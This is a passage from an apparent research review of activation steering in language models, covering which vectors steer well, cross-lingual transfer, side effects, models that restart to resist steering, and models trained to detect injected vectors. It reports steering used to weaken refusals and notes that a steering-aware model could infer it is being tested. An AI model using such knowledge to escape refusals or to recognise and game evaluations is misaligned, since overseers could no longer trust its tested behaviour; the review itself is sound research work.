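The third column shows that a high SNR still goes with better steering after differences between datasets are removed, so the ratio might help an experimenter decide which layers to try first.

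To find out why SNR works, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial hidden states by adding random features to a known direction. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between d and the true direction. Steering therefore plausibly works when averaging recovers the true direction, though the simulation assumes that a single true direction exists.

These correlations may partly reflect the length of d. Both studies seem to multiply d by the strength without first scaling it to length 1. A longer d then changes the activations more at the same strength, and both agreement and SNR tend to be higher when d is longer. This objection mostly does not apply to Braun's result on reversals, because lengthening a vector changes the size of a small effect but not its sign. Repeating both analyses with vectors of equal length would show how much of the correlation remains.

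An experimenter also can't tell from a high agreement score what the direction represents. The three invented pairs used earlier to explain the difference of means score 0.98, yet their vector changed warmth more than intent. Messages written from templates, like most of Kwon's, would probably score high simply because they are so alike.

### Fifty behaviours and no correlation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reached the opposite conclusion about separation. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, manipulation, talking like a pirate, writing in capitals and impersonating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 rated open-ended replies from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, coherence and relevance. The correlation between each behaviour's separation and its average rating was −0.045, with a 95% interval from about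 −0.32 to 0.24. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain why they found no correlation like those that Bhattarai and Alhanai found.

The two groups probably measured different things. Bas and Novak used the size of the difference between positive and negative examples without dividing it by the scatter. (In one place they describe it as a difference between activations, and in another as a difference between trait ratings.) If it was the length of d, noise would have inflated it. The expected squared length of an average over n pairs is

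‖true average‖² + (total variance of the differences)/n,

so a vector built from a few inconsistent pairs can be long for no good reason. Bas and Novak saw this pattern themselves. As they added examples, the raw separation shrank but steering improved.

They also measured success differently, using the rating of the steered replies rather than its rise above the rating of unsteered ones, so a trait the model already shows would count as highly steerable. Braun measured how quickly the balance between two prepared answers shifts, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai. A vector might do well on one measure and badly on the other.

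The effect of a direction also depends on the steering strength. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the rating for the behaviour usually rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A few formatting behaviours kept improving with stronger steering. The slope of a line fitted near zero strength does not show where the rating peaks or how high it gets. For one persona, a vegan advocate, vectors built from more examples worked at higher strengths before the replies broke down.

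The 50-behaviour study is good evidence that raw separation is useless for predicting steering success, but it did not test agreement or SNR. Nobody appears to have shown that either predicts success in open-ended replies. A fair test would be to calculate both for these 50 behaviours and check whether they predict the rise over unsteered replies.

Bas and Novak also compared kinds of behaviour and found that steering scored about as well as a prompt on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on misaligned behaviour such as deception (71.3 against 69.4), but far worse on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. That would favour steering intent, since responding to a wish for recognition takes little knowledge. But elsewhere they report that personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower than personas did,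 which is hard to reconcile with these averages. Relevance was only 44 out of 100 under steering, compared with about 80 under prompting, so many of the replies that showed the trait must have been irrelevant to the question.

### Other phrasings, languages and model sizes

A steering vector has to work on prompts unlike those it came from. Tan and colleagues built vectors from neutral prompts, then tested them on prompts with added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer mostly remained so, with rank correlations of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, but the average effect was smaller, especially on Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added text. This is a problem because people usually want to steer a model toward behaviour it doesn't already show.

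Transfer between languages is a harder test. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested it for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm. They used four models and six languages (English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German). Each vector was the average hidden state for figurative texts in one language minus the average for plain image captions in the same language. They then gave a model a plain caption in another language, asked it to continue the sentence, and added the vector to the prompt's hidden states at one layer, scaled to a length typical of that layer. Another language model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

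Across 408 combinations of model, figure and language pair, the average rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. There was a statistically clear rise in 233 combinations and a clear fall in 6. The other 169, about two in five, showed no clear change.

The gain depended on which language supplied the vector and which was being steered. On Qwen3-8B, vectors built from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but vectors from other languages slightly lowered it in Bengali. German gained more as the target (19.4 points) than as the source (6.7 points). Steering may fail in Bengali partly because the model seldom produces these figures in that language. When Liu and colleagues simply asked for them in Bengali, Qwen3-8B succeeded 20.8% of the time and Ministral-3-8B 61.1%, and Ministral was also easier to steer in Bengali.

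Liu and colleagues split each language's vector into its component along the average of the other languages' vectors and a remainder. The average worked at least as well as the language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, while the remainder did worse in all 24. Much of what makes these vectors work is evidently shared between languages, and averaging over several sources may remove features peculiar to one set of texts.

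The figurative texts may share features that aren't specific to one figure of speech. They differ from image captions in genre and tone, and when Liu and colleagues averaged the vectors for the other figures, the result also raised the rate of the intended figure. Replacing the captions with literal texts from the figurative datasets still gave gains on average, so the contrast with captions can't fully explain the effect.

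Model size made a modest difference. Liu and colleagues built separate vectors for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. When the source and target languages were the same, the average gain over six languages was 10.4 points on the smaller model and 13.8 on the larger. When the languages differed, the two models' gains were almost equal. This comparison covers only two models from one family, and it doesn't show whether a vector built for one model would work in the other. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked fairly well on all seven of their models with at least 13 billion parameters, but they saw no such pattern for function vectors.

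The average gain across languages varied widely among the four figures of speech, from 17.2 points for metaphor to 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. Irony and sarcasm are the closest of the four to communicative intent, since both depend on what the speaker is doing with the words and on a situation the hearer can recognise. The low gain for sarcasm may be partly due to the task, because a caption about a tidy kitchen gives a writer little to mock. But it is at least consistent with the concern that a fixed vector works less well the more a property depends on context.

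### What has been tested on intents

The right response to a wish for recognition depends on the situation, as with the eulogy, whereas a request for JSON means the same thing whoever sends it. This is a reason to expect more variation with intents than in most of these experiments, although direct evidence is scarce.

Kwon didn't report how many individual replies steering made worse, but his totals limit the possible number. On Qwen2.5-3B, 59 of 60 steered replies honoured the wish for recognition, so steering made at most one suitable reply unsuitable. On Llama-3.1-8B, 9 of the 60 steered replies failed, and steering could have caused anywhere from none to all 9 of those failures. Because these counts use one reply per message, they don't show smaller changes in the probability of a suitable reply. The messages also vary in object and phrasing but hardly in situation.

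Only one intent direction clearly reversed. Cheng and colleagues tested a direction for "the user wants objectivity", and it had the opposite of its intended effect even on average.

Experimenters have tested whether intents can be detected in new phrasings and whether steering by them works on several models. No published study appears to test whether agreement or SNR predicts which intents are steerable, or whether a vector for a sender's intent works in another language. Deception and manipulation in the 50-behaviour study are purposes of the model's own reply, so they don't fill this gap.

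The design that Liu and colleagues used for languages would also work for contexts. An experimenter could build a separate recognition vector from messages about each of hobbies, schoolwork, job applications and bereavement, then steer the replies in each context with the average of the other three vectors. If that worked about as well as the context's own vector, it would be good evidence for a shared direction. If it failed, a system would need a separate recognition vector for each context or a method that adapts to the message. The experimenter should generate several replies to each message and report the share of messages for which steering made the replies worse, along with the average effect.

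## Side effects, and steering that fades or is resisted

A vector that works in every context can still have side effects or fade. Kwon's recognition vector also suppressed criticism that people had asked for, and on Kwon's main model the steering effect faded as replies got longer. Researchers have measured side effects on a large scale, but they know much less about fading and resistance.

### Why one vector changes several behaviours

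Suppose a model's later layers set the amount of advice in a reply from the hidden state's projection onto a direction a, and the reply's length from its projection onto b. Adding αv to the hidden state changes the first projection by α(a · v) and the second by α(b · v). With a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8), v = (−1, 0) and α = 2, the advice projection falls by 2 and the length projection by 1.2. Length would stay the same only if v were perpendicular to b.

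A model can't keep all its directions perpendicular. A hidden state with 4,000 entries has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents many more properties than that. This overlap is usually called superposition.

Even a perpendicular vector can have side effects, because later layers can turn part of a push along one direction into a push along another. These layers are also nonlinear, so the same vector can have a side effect on one message and none on another. For example, a unit might compute max(0, x + y − 1), where steering changes x and the message determines y. Raising x from 0 to 1 then raises the unit's output from 0 to 1 if y is 1, but does nothing if y is 0.

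### How large the side effects are

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of steering on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used five steering methods to reduce hallucination, reduce social bias and, as a test of robustness, weaken refusals. After each intervention, they tested the model on the behaviours they had not tried to change. The benchmark's 18 datasets cover sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning, among other things.

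They call the unintended change entanglement and define it as

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)²].

Here y_d is the unsteered score on dataset d, y′_d is the steered score, and n is the number of datasets outside the target. If four scores change by +3, −4, 0 and 0 percentage points, entanglement is √(25/4) = 2.5 points, although the average change is only −0.25. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling and gives large changes more weight. It also lets us separate harm from benefit; in this example, the 4-point drop accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the sum of squares.

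Measured this way, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the entanglement. The balance is much closer if one simply counts changes: of 990, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were therefore larger on average. (Siu and colleagues left political views out of this calculation, because a shift in either direction is neither harmful nor beneficial in itself.)

The refusal experiments also account for roughly 70% of the total squared change, judging by the published averages. Without them, the harmful share would be about 79%, so the conclusion still holds, but the typical side effect of a well-meant intervention is smaller than the overall figures suggest. The table shows entanglement for the two other goals in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets.

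| What changed | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Social behaviour | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Reasoning | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Social behaviour matters most for steering by intent. It covers sycophancy, the model's human-like claims about itself, attempts to prolong the conversation and favouritism towards certain brands. A recognition vector could plausibly affect the first three. The figures for this row are rough, because each behaviour had only about 110 test prompts and a change of 4 points is therefore four or five replies. The language model that judged the replies also agreed only moderately well with people. Even an arbitrary disturbance would flip a few answers, and because the changes are squared, increases and decreases add up instead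 of cancelling. The same figures for random directions would be a useful comparison.

Side effects also differed between models and methods. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama away from unsupported factual claims, one method made it more faithful to the text in the prompt and another made it less faithful. Two methods that improved Llama's moral judgements also made its answers more biased. Researchers therefore can't infer the side effects of an intent vector from a study of another model.

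Two precautions reduced side effects. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Dropping this rule often more than doubled entanglement when they steered refusals or hallucination. Conditional steering, which is meant to switch on only for relevant prompts, reversed much of that increase. It did poorly for bias because the relevant prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that it switched on too often. The same could happen with messages that only hint at a wish for recognition.

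Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as an explanation for entanglement but did not test it. The replies in their benchmark were at most 64 tokens long, so the benchmark can't detect side effects that appear after that point.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Testing every behaviour after every intervention takes a lot of work. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, asked whether an experimenter could predict the side effects from the unsteered model. To measure the side effects first, they built a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as taking the initiative, showing empathy and using analogies, on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 47 and 52 of these vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they were built for.

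They then steered with each vector on 96 prompts, generating four replies per prompt at each of five strengths, or about 128,000 replies per model. Another language model rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. They measured the side effect of steering one behaviour on another as the slope of the second behaviour's rating against steering strength, multiplied by the range of strengths that left the text fluent.

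Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically clear side effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 rating points, and the largest exceeded one point on Gemma-3-4B. In a small check, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the side effects.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering tended to make replies either more elaborate, with more initiative, explanation and examples, or terser. Experimenters steering towards recognition could easily mistake terser replies for success, because these also contain less advice. They should check that the steered replies still respond to the details of what the person made. Checking the word count is not enough, because length explained at most 19% of the side effects.

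Ong and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for held-out behaviours, although many people use it to guess whether steering one behaviour will affect the other. The best of several refined versions explained at most 23%, and they could identify it only after measuring the side effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction did not show that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

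The cosine between two vectors can't fully capture the side effects of steering with them, because it is symmetric and side effects need not be. In 18% to 26% of pairs with clear effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

The forecasting method allows for this by treating the behaviour being steered differently from the behaviour being affected. It needs only 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered replies, and it has three steps:

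1. Train a linear probe r_j for each behaviour j, using hidden states from four or five layers after the steering layer.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the hidden state at that later layer from the hidden state at the steering layer.
3. For a steering vector v_i, calculate the forecast (Wv_i) · r_j. A positive value predicts an increase in behaviour j and a negative value a decrease.

The signs can differ. Suppose behaviour A's vector and probe both lie along (1, 0) and behaviour B's both lie along (0, 1), so the cosine is 0. Suppose also that W turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.3, 1). Steering towards A then raises B's score by 0.5 per unit of strength, while steering towards B lowers A's score by 0.3 per unit.

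To test the method, Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects of each vector without using any measurements of that vector. The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosines. Repeating the measurements would give a correlation of roughly 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecasts could be much better. Among the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the forecasts got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

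The paper calls side effects largely predictable, but that seems too strong when a quarter to a third of the strongest predictions have the wrong sign. The predictions were also poor at identifying the largest effects. A better guide was how strongly each behaviour responds to steering in general, which an experimenter can learn only by steering. These figures cover the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could read well, and the ratings behind them have had little human checking. One author rated replies for 15 behaviours, and agreement with the judge reached the planned level on only four, though empathy was among them.

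Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and applied the probes to the measured change in its hidden state, the correlation was still only 0.33 to 0.45. The linear matrix W was a fairly good approximation because nonlinearity was limited at these low steering strengths. Ratings departed detectably from a straight line in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and a curve fitted them only slightly better than a line. Strong steering, such as Kwon's, which used a vector as long as the hidden state, may well be less predictable.

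A forecast could warn of side effects from steering intent with little effort. An experimenter could train a probe on whether replies contain criticism, then calculate whether a recognition vector is likely to reduce it. But all 67 behaviours are properties of replies, so someone would first have to check that the method works for vectors built from what senders want.

### Models that go off topic and start again

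A vector can also lose its effect on the behaviour it was meant to change. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied one form of this, in which a model drifts off topic under steering, then breaks off and returns to the question.

Researchers gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. At every token of the response, they added a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the steered model openly started over, and scored each attempt out of 100 for how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated topic. The researchers set the strength of each feature so that first attempts scored about 30. They counted a response as resistance if it contained a restart and the last attempt scored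 higher than the first.

In one case, McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions. The model began its answer to a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sound explanation. The score rose from 0 for the first attempt to 75 for the second. The second attempt also mentioned Snell's law, which is from optics, so the steering still had some influence.

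Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered responses and improved in about half of those, which gives a resistance rate of 3.8%. The rate was below 1% for each of the other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma-2 models. No restarts occurred in 7,892 responses without steering. Vectors made by contrasting Wikipedia texts gave a similar rate on Llama-3.3-70B, 3.6%, so the effect is not limited to sparse autoencoders. But only Llama-3.3-70B showed the effect at a substantial rate, and it differs from the other models in training as well as size.

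These rates don't count cases where the model drifts back to its unsteered behavior without mentioning a mistake. In Kwon's longer replies, for instance, the model drifted from acknowledgement into advice, apparently without mentioning one. The 3.8% is therefore a poor measure of how often steering fades.

The model may have corrected itself because it detected something wrong with its hidden states, or because it processed its own off-topic text. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses and gave them to the same model as the start of its reply, without steering. This kept the off-topic text but removed the added vector from the model's hidden states.

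The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the vector seems to make both restarting and recovering harder. This result can be explained without assuming that the model monitors its own activations.

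A second experiment asked why the model stays on topic after a restart, since the vector is still there. One explanation is that a model tends to continue whatever it has just written. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 responses in which the model had recovered and compared three kinds of steered text:

| What the model had before it | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
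| Its own restart | 54.5 |

An on-topic passage of the same length as the recovered text helped, but only about half as much as the model's own restart. McKenzie and colleagues take this as a sign that recent on-topic text doesn't fully explain the resistance. Some of the difference may come from how they chose the responses. In all 447, the model had improved after restarting, so the last row contains text already selected for success, while the other rows contain fresh attempts. Generating new continuations after each restart would be a fairer comparison. An explicit statement such as "I made a mistake" may also be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text.

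Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to resistance. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched questions and answers. Switching them off lowered the resistance rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features left it about the same (4.2%). But the 26 features may help the model compare a question with the text of an answer, so this result doesn't show that the model detects the vector itself.

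Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect. This instruction raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the resistance rate to 14.8%. Developers who steer a model should therefore check the rest of the prompt for instructions that could counteract the steering vector. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also made restarts more common, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

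A vector for intent would probably cause fewer restarts than a vector about body positions. A warm reply to someone who shared a birdhouse is on topic, so the model has little to correct. The most likely exception is a recognition vector applied while the model replies to someone who asked for blunt criticism. If the model stopped congratulating them and listed the faults, the steering would have failed, but the person would have received the criticism they asked for.

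### Detecting a vector without resisting it

Models can learn to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their hidden states and which concept it represented. Each vector was the hidden state for a prompt about a concept, such as London, minus the average hidden state for neutral words. Training used 500 concepts, plus examples with no vector or only random noise so that the models couldn't succeed by always reporting steering.

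On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of the injected vectors after training, up from 7.9% before. It named the concept in 71.2% of cases and reported no injections when there was no vector. After training, the other models detected between 43% and 95% of the injections.

The models learned to detect vectors similar to those used in training, rather than anything unusual in their activations. On Gemma-2-9B, detection was between 64% and 96% for vectors built by other methods that had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the training vectors. It was never above 9% for methods that gave a cosine similarity below 0.3. The model also correctly dismissed 94% of random vectors of the same length. A model trained this way might therefore miss a vector for intent unless it resembled the training vectors.

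Detection training made models more susceptible to steering in a test by Fonseca Rivera and Africa. They used 150 factual questions and vectors that pushed five of the models towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often after the training. The increase ranged from 4.3 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B to 25.4 on Gemma-2-9B, where the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

This result rules out any simple link between detection and resistance, but it doesn't show that awareness itself makes a model easier to steer. At high steering strengths, the original models often wrote nonsense, which counted as not giving the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the answer they were pushed towards. The training also reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 74% to 51% on a test of general knowledge and from 83% to 13% on school mathematics, and a model that knows less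 is presumably easier to push into an error. Another trained model refused harmful requests less often even without steering. Isolating the effect of detection would require comparing these models with others fine-tuned equally heavily on something unrelated.

The training also rewarded the models only for reporting a vector, not for undoing its effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the later layers gradually turned the added vectors towards one shared direction, which then led to the report. Their average cosine with that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the vector was added, to about 0.75 at layer 41. The original push towards a wrong answer could continue alongside this signal.

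A single linear map plus a constant predicted the change at layer 41 quite well for new concepts, with a cosine of 0.85. This independently supports the kind of map that Ong and colleagues use in their forecasts. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa added the predicted change directly at layer 41, the model was as likely to report an injection as it was under normal steering.

Detection matters most when researchers use steering to test a model, for example by subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness. A model that recognised the intervention could infer that it was being tested. The untrained models detected at most about 8% of injections, so the concern applies to models that have learned to detect steering, whether by design or not.

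### Reasoning without words and conversations that change

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing it out. At each intermediate step, they feed a hidden state directly back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary reasoning model chooses a token and reads it back. These models produce text only at the end. Work from September 2026 suggests that interventions on the intermediate steps barely affect the text, even though those steps look like an ideal place to steer.

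One possible reason is that the model can still attend to the original message when it writes its answer, so it may rely very little on the continuous steps in between. An experimenter could check by transplanting those steps from one message to another. If the answer stays the same, a steering vector would be more likely to work if it were added while the model writes the final text.

Ordinary conversations raise a different problem, because people change what they want during them. Someone may share a birdhouse to have it noticed, enjoy the response, and then ask whether the roof will leak. A July 2026 benchmark focuses on user intent that evolves in this way. A fixed steering vector will probably handle such conversations badly, because it adds the same push in every turn, whatever the latest message asks for. This is an inference from how steering works, not a result of that benchmark.

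Kwon's figures for single messages give a rough idea of the cost. On Qwen2.5-3B, steering raised the share of suitable replies by 33 percentage points when people wanted recognition and lowered it by 70 points when they wanted criticism. If a share p of the turns in a conversation called for recognition and the rest for criticism, steering throughout would break even when

0.33p = 0.70(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.68. The vector would do more harm than good unless people wanted recognition in more than about two thirds of their turns. This assumes that the same rates hold in longer conversations, which nobody appears to have tested.

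The obvious remedy is to read the intent again after each message and steer only when the intent calls for it. The probe would need training on later turns as well as opening messages, because the hidden state after "And the roof?" also carries information about everything before it. The vector may also keep influencing the model for a while after it is switched off. Chat systems usually save time by storing and reusing earlier computation, so the model would still attend to values it computed under steering. The developer can clear these by processing the conversation again without the vector, but the earlier replies remain in the text, and a model that has just written three turns of warm praise may continue in that tone.
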